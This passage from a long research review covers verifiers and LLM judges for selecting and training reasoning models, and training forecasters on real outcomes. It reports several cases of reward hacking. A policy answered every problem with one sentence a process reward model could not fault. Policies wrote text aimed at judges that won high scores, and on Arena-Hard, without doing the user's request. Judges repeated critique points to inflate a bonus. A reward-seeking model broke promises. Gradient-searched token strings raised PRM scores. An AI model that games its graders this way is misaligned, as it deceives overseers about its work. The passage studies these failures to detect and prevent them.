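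The strength of the model that wrote the answer mainly affected how verifiers graded wrong answers. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a stronger model. Nearly all verifiers showed a similar decline. The comparison used only problems that every model got wrong at least once, so the decline wasn't simply due to strong models failing on harder problems. This filter could favour problems with a mistake in the answer key, where a strong model's "wrong" answer is really right. That may explain some of the drop from 68% to 17%, but probably not most of it.

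In the cases that Zhou and colleagues examined, weak models tended to contradict themselves, which gave the verifier a reason to reject the answer. Strong models made an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reasoned consistently from it. The detailed heatwave plan also builds consistently on an early mistake. As models improve, more of their remaining errors will likely be of this kind.

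The share of wrong answers a verifier rejects has a large effect on selection. Suppose a policy is right 60% of the time and a verifier passes 95% of its right answers. If the verifier rejects 68% of wrong answers, a passed answer is right 82% of the time. If it rejects only 17%, a passed answer is right 63% of the time, barely above the policy's original 60%.

How much a stronger verifier helps depends on the difficulty of the problem and the model that wrote the answer. Verifiers that solved more problems themselves were generally better at judging answers, and this relationship was nearly linear on problems of medium difficulty. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy (the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected) levelled off at around 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o had little advantage over the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B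 on very easy or very hard problems, or on answers by strong models.

The gains were largest for weak and medium models, whose errors are easier to catch. On a set of 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, filtering answers with GPT-4o reduced the gap between Gemma2-9B and the larger Gemma2-27B from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5. All these models are now old, but Zhou and colleagues found that the writer's strength had the same effect in a further test with reasoning models.

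### When more selection makes answers worse

With a pass-or-fail verifier and questions of fixed difficulty, extra attempts are useless at worst. Picking the highest score can do real harm. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* contains the classic measurement. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judges and supplied the "true" quality of each response. Smaller reward models learned from its preferences, and the researchers then used the small models' scores to select among as many as 60,000 responses. True quality first rose and then fell, following the formula

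R = d(α − βd), where d = √KL and KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

R is the gain in true quality. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far selection has moved the responses away from what the policy usually writes. The constant α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β how strongly further selection pulls it down, so quality peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the formula gives:

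| Responses to choose from | d | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The researchers chose the formula using data up to N = 1,000 and then tested it at 60,000, so it is more convincing than a curve fitted afterwards. In the normal-distribution model described earlier, quality never falls as N grows. The researchers attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which selection finds responses unlike those the small model learned from. However, their "true" quality was also a model's score, and the responses were answers to general instructions, not reasoning traces.

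Later work has shown that such a fall is possible but not inevitable. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly broad conditions, true quality under best-of-N selection has at most one turning point as N grows. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", although it includes the case where quality rises throughout.

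*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines the effect of training data, for which the older study had found no clear formula. The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge of true quality and up to 8,192 responses per question. The maximum gain from selection grew roughly with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the verifier. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(ln M), increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, would raise it by only 40%. A formula with ln M fitted almost as well for the smallest verifier, but less well for the two larger ones.

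One remedy is to rely less on the top score. Soft best-of-N selection picks an answer at random but gives higher-scoring answers a better chance. Khalaf and colleagues found that tuning this kind of method reduced the harm. In robot control, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports only a modest benefit. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead subtracts points from answers that look unfamiliar to the reward model, and reports that quality then kept improving as N grew.

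Iyengar proves that when a verifier selects from very many answers, success depends on how often its very highest-scoring answers are right. The verifier's average accuracy may not show this. Selection using a combined score from many judges and reward models gave the right answer 86–93% of the time on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, compared with about 81% for selection by LLM judges. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same method was right only about 43% of the time, less than selection with a single judge call per answer (46–49%).

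### Where selection helps

The early successes of process reward models in mathematics came from using them to select answers. Newer verifiers can do very well on suitable tasks. On Countdown, a puzzle where the solver must reach a target number by arithmetic, *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) reports that a verifier chose a wrong answer on 3.1% of puzzles, compared with 24.7% for a majority vote. These figures cover only puzzles for which the 32 samples included both right and wrong answers.

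Such gains may come partly from the verifier's own ability to answer the question. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) separates this ability from the ability to choose between answers by also asking the verifier the question without showing it any candidates. The policy, Qwen3.5-27B, answered each question about a video eight times, and a second model watched the video and chose an answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

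| Questions and verifier | Majority vote | Verifier alone | Verifier selecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video-Holmes, Phi-3.5-V | 58.9 | 32.5 | 51.8 |
| Video-Holmes, GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.9 | 54.1 | 62.0 |
| TempCompass, Muse Spark 1.1 | 79.2 | 88.3 | 87.2 |
| VRBench, Muse Spark 1.1 | 91.0 | 84.1 | 87.8 |

On TempCompass, selection beat the vote by eight points, but Muse did slightly better when it answered without the candidates. Selection beat both the vote and the verifier alone only with GPT-5.6 Sol on Video-Holmes. Even there, coverage was 78.8%, so selection missed most of the possible gain. Verifiers sometimes chose an answer that wasn't among the candidates, and when the researchers gave no credit for such choices, the best lead over the vote on Video-Holmes was no longer statistically reliable. Comparing selection with the verifier's own answers would also be useful for forecasts, where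 a verifier that picks well may simply be the better forecaster.

Asking more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In the data that Iyengar analysed, a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500 were accepted by at least six of eight LLM judges, and using the majority verdict of nine judge calls instead of a single call barely changed the results. On GPQA, majority voting raised success by up to 4.8 points. Rejecting answers can also do harm when there are no alternatives. For software repairs with one attempt per task, rejecting doubtful repairs cut the share of tasks solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier also rejected correct repairs.

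### From selection to training

Selection experiments test a verifier only on answers that the policy already writes. Suppose the policy writes a certain kind of bad answer once in a million attempts, and the verifier gives it full marks. Choosing among 100 answers would expose the flaw on about one question in 10,000, so a test on a few thousand questions would probably miss it. Training on the same score can make such answers common. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, found that reward models that did well at selection could fail to help in training or even make the policy worse.

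Training isn't always the more fragile use, however. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, deliberately damaged an answer checker and used it to choose among 32 answers to each of 512 school arithmetic problems:

| Checker | Right answers after selection (%) |
|---|---|
| Perfect | 77.2 |
| 10% of verdicts reversed at random | 53.1 |
| 30% reversed | 28.7 |
| 50% reversed | 21.1 |
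| Checks only the answer's format | 21.3 |
| No selection | 20.9 |

Reversing 10% of verdicts removed 43% of the possible gain from selection but barely affected training, because random errors largely average out over many updates. Checking only the format is a systematic error, which doesn't average out, and the model trained this way learned the format much better than the arithmetic. At selection, the format checker and the checker with half its verdicts reversed look equally useless, but only the format checker consistently trains the model toward a wrong target.

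## Training experiments: models rewarded for reasoning that a verifier likes

A policy trained on a verifier's scores gets thousands of chances to find any weakness in the verifier. In 2026 experiments, policies found weaknesses in both PRMs and LLM judges.

### One round of GRPO

Most of these experiments used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model being trained generates a group of answers, often eight, and the verifier scores them. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

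The adjustment works on tokens, the words and word fragments that a model writes one at a time, and every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If a high-scoring plan contains a careful estimate and a pompous opening, the update makes both more likely. Over many groups, only features that tend to go with higher scores keep getting reinforced. Pompous openings will be among them if the verifier gives higher scores to plans that have them.

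Two safeguards limit how far the policy moves. The first caps the effect of each update. For each token, the program compares the probability under the updated policy with the probability under the policy that wrote it:

ratio = new probability / old probability

term for the token = min(ratio × advantage, clipped ratio × advantage)

With clipping limits of 0.8 and 1.3, a token in a good answer stops adding to the objective once its probability has risen by 30%, and a token in a bad answer stops once its probability has fallen by 20%. The second safeguard, which is optional, subtracts a penalty of β times the KL divergence between the current policy and the original one. This keeps the policy's output similar to the text it wrote before training.

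Neither safeguard checks whether an answer is right. Clipping also reduces how much the policy changes in a single round, but it doesn't limit the total change over a thousand rounds.

A bad answer that the policy writes only once in a million attempts can still become its usual answer. A run that samples eight answers to each of 1,000 questions, and does this 1,000 times, produces 8 million answers, so the bad answer would appear about eight times even if training never made it more common. If it scores higher than the other seven answers in its group, and those seven have equal scores, its advantage is √7, or about 2.65, the highest possible in a group of eight. Its frequency would then have to double only about 20 times for it to become the policy's usual answer.

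### Two runs in which only the score improved

Tiwari and colleagues used GRPO to train a small policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with a PRM's score as the reward. They did one run with the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM and one with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM. The questions came from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition with short numerical answers, so the researchers could track the policy's accuracy during training without including it in the reward.

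| | Skywork PRM | Qwen PRM |
|---|---|---|
| How step scores become the reward | Last score | Lowest score |
| Reward reached | Above 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Accuracy | Peaked at 3–4% | Fell to 0% |
| What the policy wrote | Elaborate but flawed solutions | One opening sentence |

In the Skywork run, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8. That PRM's last score is meant to estimate the chance that a solution is right. The starting average was already too high, but not absurdly so. After training, no more than 4% of answers were right, so the score overstated the policy's success at least twentyfold and was useless as an estimate.

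The Qwen run went wrong faster, with the reward reaching its maximum within the first 100 training steps. The policy had stopped solving problems and answered every one with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The verifier had nothing to mark as wrong because the sentence makes no mathematical claim. Since the reward is the lowest score given to any reasoning step, adding a second step could only have kept the reward the same or lowered it.

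After that, GRPO could not recover. Eight identical answers get the same score, so none is above the group's average and the update has nothing to reinforce.

It is debatable whether the Qwen PRM made a mistake. It is meant to find the first wrong step, and a careful human marker wouldn't find one in that sentence either. The mistake was to use a score for the absence of errors as a score for solving the problem. Withholding the reward from any text without a final answer would block this exploit, though a policy might then learn to state an answer with as little reasoning as possible. The Skywork failure has no such simple fix, because those solutions look like attempts at the problem.

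### How much of the gain was style

The Skywork policy might have learned better mathematics that still fell short of right answers, or it might have learned only to write in a way the PRM liked. Tiwari and colleagues tried to separate the two by rewording the trained policy's solutions without changing their mathematical content. They used problems from the 2025 AIME, which the policy had not trained on. The average scores were:

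- 0.246 for solutions by the original policy
- 0.641 for solutions by the trained policy
- 0.472 for the trained policy's solutions after rewording

Training therefore added 0.395 to the score, and rewording took away 0.169 of that:

style share = (0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) = 0.169 / 0.395 ≈ 43%

Tiwari and colleagues attribute this 43% to style and the remaining 57% to content. "Content" here means whatever survives rewording, which is not necessarily better reasoning. It could include the number of steps, the choice of method, or an elaborate but useless calculation. Accuracy on the training problems stayed near zero, so much of the 57% must also be undeserved credit.

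The 43% is a rough figure. The comparison lacks reworded solutions by the original policy, which would show how much rewording lowers the score of an unoptimised solution. If it lowers the score by 0.02, the average drop for the larger Skywork PRM in the editing tests, the style share falls to 38%. The share could also be higher than 43%, because a reworded solution may keep some of its original style.

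The policy's methods carried over only partly to new problems. Its reward rose by about 0.7 on the problems it trained on and by about 0.4 on new ones.

### Why rewording mattered only after training

These results seem to conflict with the editing tests, in which rewording barely changed scores. Rewording the trained policy's solutions lowered their scores by 0.169 on average, more than three times the standard deviation in the editing tests.

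Both results can be right, because they concern different texts. Rewording an ordinary solution replaces one ordinary style with another, and the PRM scores the two about the same. Training, however, moves a policy over many rounds towards the wordings that the PRM scores highest, so almost any rewording of the policy's output lowers the score. A test on ordinary solutions can show that a PRM scores the tested styles about equally, but it can't rule out that the PRM favours some other style that a policy could learn.

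The PRMs also differed in size. The editing tests used one with 7 billion parameters, and the training run used one with 1.5 billion. The smaller one may be more sensitive to wording, and another experiment by Tiwari and colleagues suggests that its scores are easier to inflate. They searched for a string of 100 tokens that would raise the PRM's scores when added to eight flawed solutions. The search used the PRM's gradients, which indicate how each change to the tokens would affect the score. They then added the same string to eight flawed solutions to other problems.

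| PRM | Searched solutions, before | After | New solutions, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5B | 0.237 | 0.954 | 0.305 | 0.924 |
| Skywork, 7B | 0.287 | 0.346 | 0.320 | 0.377 |
| Qwen, 7B | 0.658 | 0.437 | 0.287 | 0.245 |

The strings consisted mostly of formatting marks and connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus". On the small Skywork PRM, the string tripled the score of solutions it had not been fitted to, while the larger version's scores barely changed. The sample was only eight solutions, but the difference between the two models is large.

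The Qwen PRM's scores on the searched solutions fell. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this to its use of the lowest step score, which extra text can't easily raise. Part of the fall probably came simply from inserting text between the question and the solution, where this PRM's strings were placed. A single inserted token lowered the average from 0.658 to 0.355, and longer strings recovered a little of that.

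But during training, the PRM that resisted this attack started giving top scores to worthless text sooner than the other PRM did. The policy could leave out the solution entirely, whereas the search could only add tokens to a flawed one. Resistance to one kind of pressure is therefore weak evidence of resistance to another, even when the first attacker has access to the model's internals.

### A weak policy and very hard problems

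The choice of policy and problems makes some of these results look worse than they are. A policy with 1.5 billion parameters almost never solves an AIME problem. If it succeeds in 1% of attempts, a group of eight contains a right answer only about 8% of the time. Even a perfect verifier would have had few successes to reinforce, so the PRMs can't be the only reason accuracy stayed flat. A stronger policy or easier problems might have produced enough right answers for training to reinforce them instead of the tricks.

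This explanation doesn't account for the gap between score and accuracy. Even a perfect verifier might not have improved the policy, but its scores would have stayed low along with the accuracy.

The study also covers only one policy and two PRMs, both older models made for mathematics. It shows that a policy can find these weaknesses through ordinary training, without anyone looking for them, but not how often that happens with larger policies, newer verifiers, or a reward that includes other terms. Hou's experiments with damaged answer checkers showed that random mistakes in a verifier do much less harm, so the outcome depends heavily on whether the mistakes follow a pattern that a policy can learn.

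### Judges that agree on a test but train different policies

Many recent systems use LLM judges instead of PRMs. Judges that reason before they score do better on most tests, but they may not be safer to train on. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compared them with judges that don't reason, in a controlled setting at Meta and Yale. The policies answered general instructions, including requests for essays, without writing any reasoning first, so the judges graded whole responses instead of reasoning traces. Like reasoning verifiers, these judges had no correct answer to check against.

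Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, as the reference judge. It scored about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce those scores. The non-reasoning judges learned to give a score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning and scores, then were trained with GRPO and rewarded for scoring close to the reference judge.

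Each tuned judge then supplied the reward for training three policies with between 4 and 8 billion parameters. Instead of taking the judge's most likely score s, the reward averaged over all the scores it considered possible:

reward = Σ s × p(s)

A judge that puts 70% probability on an 8 and 30% on a 9 gives a reward of 8.3. GRPO can therefore distinguish between responses that would both have received an 8, but a slight shift in the judge's confidence is also enough to reinforce a response.

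The table shows how well some of the tuned judges agreed with the reference judge on 738 test examples, and how the reference judge rated the policies trained with those tuned judges. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, so 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Tuned judge | Agreement | Policies, according to the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Improved, then collapsed |
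| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning learned without imitation | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning learned without imitation | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning learned by imitation | 85.9 | Rose to very high scores |
| 8B, reasoning learned by imitation | 89.3 | Rose to very high scores |

All the agreement figures lie within five points of each other, and they don't predict how well the trained policies score with the reference judge. The 14B judge with rubrics agreed with the reference judge slightly more than any other judge in the table, yet the policies trained with it ended up exploiting it. The 4B judge that had learned to reason by imitation agreed less than either 14B judge, but its policies scored far higher with the reference judge.

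The reason is probably that the test contains ordinary responses, written by a variety of models before this training. The tuned judges give those responses nearly the same scores. But a policy in training soon writes responses unlike any in the test, and the judges can give those completely different scores.

### What didn't prevent the collapse

Most policies trained on non-reasoning judges eventually got the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while the reference judge's scores for them rose and then fell. Earlier work on reward models had found the same pattern. With a larger judge, the reference scores peaked higher and fell later, but all the policies showed severe reward hacking by the end. Adding a KL penalty didn't stop the hacking.

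Policies trained on a judge that used rubrics still learned to exploit it. The reference judge wrote criteria for each instruction, and a 14B judge used them both during its own training and when it graded the policies. Rubrics raised the 14B model's agreement with the reference judge from 41.7 to 60.9 before any tuning, but added only two points after tuning. A rubric makes a standard more precise, but the same model still has to decide whether a response meets it.

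Stopping early would have kept some of the gains, since the policies improved before they got worse. Goel and colleagues did something similar when they used an earlier version of their rubric-trained research planner for the comparison by experts. To know when to stop, a developer needs a second measure of quality that the policy hasn't learned to exploit, because the training score keeps rising even as the policy gets worse.

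Having the judge reason for longer had a clearer effect. Liu and colleagues trained 8B judges to reason briefly, moderately or at length, averaging 43, 200 and 982 tokens per verdict. The policies trained on the briefest judge showed the worst reward hacking, and those trained on the one that reasoned longest got the highest scores from the reference judge. This training takes a lot of compute. The main experiments used 32 GPUs for the policy and another 32 for the judge, and 1,200 training steps took about five days.

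### High scores for text aimed at the judge

The policies trained on imitating reasoning judges look successful on every measure so far. Their own judges gave them high scores, and so did the much stronger reference judge, which had never supplied their rewards directly. Improvement was slow for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then suddenly became much faster.

Liu and colleagues then read the responses. Those from the best-studied policy, based on Llama-3.1-8B, consisted mainly of text aimed at the judge that got it to give a high mark, and they didn't carry out the user's request. The researchers inspected more than 100 responses and found the same strategy throughout. The sudden improvement probably came when the policy discovered this strategy.

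The judge's instructions already contained rules against this kind of text, because policies in the researchers' preliminary experiments had produced something similar. The researchers tried several further changes, including rules that described the new strategy, but the reference judge still failed to detect it.

The strategy also worked on a judge from outside the experiment. Arena-Hard is a widely used benchmark in which a judge, here GPT-4.1, compares each response with one by another model. On its creative writing questions, the trained Llama policy scored 89.6%, behind OpenAI's o3 (92.4%) but ahead of DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and Gemini 2.5 (85.2%). It scored 39.1% on the benchmark's harder questions. A second Llama policy, trained on a reasoning judge that compares two responses at a time, learned a related strategy and scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard questions,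 almost level with o3.

On the leaderboard, a small model from 2024 appears to have caught up with some of the best models of 2025. The two policies based on Qwen models did much worse on Arena-Hard, so whether the strategy transfers depends on the starting model. GPT-4.1 is also an older judge that doesn't reason before it answers, and current judges may be harder to deceive. But the reference judge, which reasons at length, was deceived too.

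### Why a better copy can be a worse guide

Only the policies trained with the best-trained judges could fool the reference judge. The cruder judges likely had weaknesses that the reference judge didn't share, so policies that learned to exploit them scored lower with the reference judge. The best-trained judges had learned to imitate the reference judge's reasoning and probably copied some of its weaknesses, so a policy that learned to fool them could also fool the reference judge.

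If this explanation is right, the non-reasoning judges had an advantage, even though they were generally worse. The reference judge could detect the failure of the policies trained on them, so anyone with access to it could have stopped the training. The policies trained on the reasoning judges failed in a way that both judges missed.

Liu and colleagues conclude that training an effective judge requires access to the reference judge's reasoning, and suggest that supervising the process can be critical. Their results support the first point only if an "effective" judge is one that trains policies to earn high marks from the reference judge. The best-studied policy earned high marks without doing what users had asked, so the experiment doesn't show that supervising a judge's reasoning leads to better responses.

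The same problem affects any experiment that treats one model's score as the true quality of another model's responses, as *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did. This design works as long as the policy can't fool the model that supplies the "true" score. Once the policy can, researchers will mistake its high scores for success unless someone reads the responses.

### Critiques that repeat themselves

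Judges can learn the same faults when developers reward them for their reasoning. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, trained judges that read two responses, write a critique and pick the better one. Since there are only two options, a judge can pick correctly by guessing or despite a poor critique. The researchers compared models' critiques with human critiques of the same responses. They estimated that, among the cases in which the judge picked the right response, the critique was flawed in 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44% for a specialised judge with 7 billion parameters.

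The researchers therefore added a bonus for critiques that resembled the human ones. Another language model extracted the main points of both critiques and measured their overlap. The first measure was recall, the share of the human's points that the judge also made. The judge learned to make too many points, because an extra point can raise recall but never lower it. Its reward rose while its benchmark results got worse.

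The next measure, F1, also takes account of precision, which is the share of the judge's own points that match a human one:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This penalizes irrelevant points. For a while, the bonus improved the judges' choices. But with longer training, the judge learned to write the same critique over and over. Its output became extremely long, the bonus rose to implausible levels, and the judge picked the right response less often.

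A judge could get the bonus by repeating a point. Suppose a person makes two points and the judge makes four, one of which matches. Precision is 1/4, recall is 1/2, and F1 is 0.33. If the judge writes the matching point five more times and the measuring model counts each copy, precision rises to 6/9 and F1 to 0.57. The researchers gave the bonus whenever F1 was above 0.5, so only the critique with the repeated point would receive it.

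Wang and colleagues responded by telling the measuring model to check for repeated arguments first. This repair is sensible, but they could write it only after noticing the trick. It is also the project's second repair, and each measure had looked reasonable until a model trained on it. In a test with 49 labelled examples, the recall measure had even been the most accurate, at 94%.

The project also measured how a verifier goes out of date. Human critiques are expensive, so the researchers trained a separate model to predict the bonus for examples without human critiques. When they trained it only once, its accuracy gradually declined because of changes in the judge's critiques rather than in the subject matter. When they kept updating it on new critiques that they could compare with human ones, its accuracy held up.

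### From one trick to a general habit

A policy could also go beyond a single trick and learn to work out what its grader rewards, then do that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, and tested for it in versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. After further training on documents that described a grader as rewarding task completion, a late version broke an explicit promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% when the documents said the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. In a course project called *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect with versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find it.

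### Noticing the problem before outcomes arrive

In the AIME runs, anyone could see the problem by plotting accuracy next to the reward. A developer who uses a verifier's scores to train a policy to forecast next year's events would have to wait a year to make that comparison.

A developer can run the rewording test without checking outcomes, by rewording a sample of traces at intervals during training and seeing whether this lowers their scores more than it did at the start. But the test detects only rewards for style. After rewording, the Skywork policy's solutions still scored 0.472, nearly twice as much as the original policy's, so a developer who trusted the reworded score would still have thought the policy had improved a lot.

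Another option is to add a second judge, which works when its weaknesses differ from those of the judge used in training. The reference judge exposed the policies trained on non-reasoning judges for this reason, but it failed when the training judge was a close copy of it. GPT-4.1 also failed, even though it came from outside the experiment and compared responses in a different way. Adding more judges may therefore help less than one might expect.

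Reading the outputs takes little time, and it revealed problems that both judges missed. Developers can use warning signs such as growing length, repeated passages or a sudden jump in reward to decide when to read. But reading worked here because the outputs were obviously bad, such as a one-sentence solution or a response that ignored the request.

A policy trained to write plans like the detailed heatwave plan would give readers no such clue. Rewording the plans would not change its estimates, a second judge would probably also give them full marks, and a human reader would find the analysis sensible. If training had also taught the policy to prefer large effects because they make explanations fuller, the only sign would be that actual demand was repeatedly 106 when the plans' estimate was 118.

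## Comparisons with training that checks outcomes

A developer can reward plans for how closely their forecasts match actual demand. Plans that estimate the heat's effect at 18 units would then score lower than plans that estimate it at 6, however well either reads. The developer must wait for the outcomes or find past questions whose outcomes the model hasn't already learned.

### A forecaster rewarded for its Brier score

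Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events. For each question, the model read news headlines from before a randomly chosen date, reasoned, and gave a probability f. Once the outcome o was known, its reward was the negative Brier score:

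reward = −(f − o)²

The model saw each question only once, in date order, because repeated passes taught it the outcomes. Some runs added 100,000 automatically generated questions. All 1,265 test questions came after the last training question had resolved. Another model flagged questions whose headlines contained later information so the team could remove them.

The table gives the main results. Calibration error is the gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened, averaged over ten equal groups of forecasts. Lower is better in both columns.

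| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Trained with modified GRPO | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| Trained with ReMax, seven runs combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training closed about 40% of the gap between the original model and the market. The combined forecasts from several runs of ReMax, an alternative to GRPO, were significantly more accurate than those of o1, a much larger model, but combining runs usually helps any forecaster. The modified GRPO model led o1 by nearly as much, but that lead was not statistically significant.

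Turtel and colleagues also ran a simulation in which each model bet one share on every test question. Bets based on the ReMax forecasts cost $433 and made a profit of $52, while those based on o1's forecasts made $39. The untrained model made a profit too, so the profits are weak evidence that training worked.

In the larger runs, the reward combined an outcome check with an automatic scorer that deducted points for gibberish, passages in other languages and missing explanations, and could add a bonus for the quality of an explanation. Without these safeguards, some answers switched between Chinese and English mid-sentence. The Brier score doesn't depend on the text around the predicted probability, so nothing else in the reward discouraged this.

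### Outcome rewards that teach the wrong probabilities

Standard GRPO made the forecaster very overconfident. Without the safeguards, 39.3% of its forecasts were within ten percentage points of 0 or 100%, and many were exactly 0 or 100%. It gave a probability of zero that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times in a press appearance, although its reasoning described this only as very unlikely. When Turtel and colleagues stopped dividing by the group's standard deviation, the share of extreme forecasts fell to 7.9%.

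A group of two answers shows why the division matters. Suppose an event has a true probability of 80%, and the policy's two answers are 0.75 and 0.85. They are equally far from the truth, so training should favour neither. The table shows the advantage of the 0.85 answer.

| | Event happens (80%) | Event doesn't happen (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | +1 | −1 | +0.6 |
| Without the division | +0.02 | −0.08 | 0 |

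The higher of two forecasts scores slightly better when the event happens and much worse when it doesn't. Dividing by the standard deviation makes these two differences the same size, so only how often the event happens matters. If the event is more likely than not, the higher forecast then has the advantage on average, and training keeps pushing towards 100%.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, extend the analysis to questions with several possible outcomes. For large groups, they prove that standard GRPO pulls the forecast for outcome k towards a distorted target:

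target for outcome k ∝ qₖ / (σₖ + ε)

Here qₖ is the correct probability given the evidence, σₖ is the standard deviation of the policy's scores if outcome k happens, and ε is a small constant. The target is correct only if σₖ is the same for every outcome. With more than two outcomes, the distortion can also make forecasts too cautious. In the experiments, the division made the Brier score worse but hardly changed how often the outcome the model rated most likely was right, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

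Open-ended questions, where the model gives an answer and a confidence level, create another loophole. Under the ordinary Brier score, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with a probability of zero. The instructions in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) use a score of −(1 − p)² for a right answer and −1 − p² for a wrong one, where p is the stated confidence. If the answer's true chance of being right is q, reporting p = q maximizes the expected score, which is then q² − 1. That rises with q, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

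### Forecasters that do their own research

The 14B model had to rely on the headlines it received. In 2026, several teams trained models that search for evidence themselves, so training on outcomes also rewards good searching. Ye and colleagues divide a forecaster's expected shortfall into an information gap, which comes from failing to find relevant articles, and a reporting gap, which comes from drawing the wrong probability from the articles it found.

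They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, on 1,028 Polymarket events. It forecast each event on several dates, searching only news published by each date. On 230 later events, its Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626, and the outcome it rated most likely was correct in 50.5% of forecasts, up from 41.6%. These Brier scores add up the errors for every possible outcome, so they aren't comparable with the 14B model's. Giving every outcome the same probability would have scored 0.771, only slightly worse than the model before training. When the researchers swapped the evidence gathered by the original and trained models, they found that training had improved both searching and reporting.

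Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained a smaller open model on 2,113 yes-or-no questions and report that it beat every frontier model they tested. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.254, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5. A difference of 0.002 over 265 questions could easily be chance, and always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. The questions were hard, because the team kept only those with market probabilities between 10% and 90%, but the market scored 0.189. The improvement in calibration is more convincing, with calibration error falling from 0.185 to 0.128. The model also went from answering 79% of questions to nearly all of them.

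Other projects also report gains. *Future-as-Label* (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on resolved events, and it forecast more accurately than a much larger model without this training. *FutureWorld* (2026) trained agents on real outcomes for eight consecutive days and found that their forecasts improved. But when *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), which supplied the questions for *AlphaBet*, tested 12 agents with research tools, none matched the market's forecasts.

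Neither Turtel and colleagues nor Afifi and colleagues trained a second copy of their model on a judge's grades, so their results don't show how much better outcomes are than reasoning scores as a reward. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) offers a rough parallel. A model rewarded for passing tests reached 15.4% on a coding benchmark after 100 training steps, while one rewarded for its own certainty had declined to 9.3% by step 200.

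### A good forecast from stale research

In one example that Afifi and colleagues published, the trained model forecast, as of 11 June 2026, whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June 2026. It searched for Trump's positions in the 2024 campaign, found an article from August 2024, and listed as an uncertainty what Trump might do "if elected 2024". It gave a probability of 20%. No meeting took place, so the forecast had an excellent Brier score of 0.04.

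Any competent reader would have rejected this reasoning, because it treats an election from 19 months earlier as still to come. Averaged over many questions, such research should score lower than research that uses current news, but on this question the outcome check would have given the answer 0.96 out of 1 in training. In *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu et al. (2026) warn of a related fault, which is that a reward for a single outcome can teach a model to write reasoning that rationalises that outcome.

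A reasoning verifier could catch the stale article, and checking the outcome could reveal the bad estimates that a verifier can't detect. Several teams have therefore tried using both in one reward. Their experiments are in code and mathematics, where a program can check each outcome immediately.

### Grading reasoning only when the code works

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior-GRPO*, let the reasoning score count only if the program passes all its tests:

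reward = F + O + O × T

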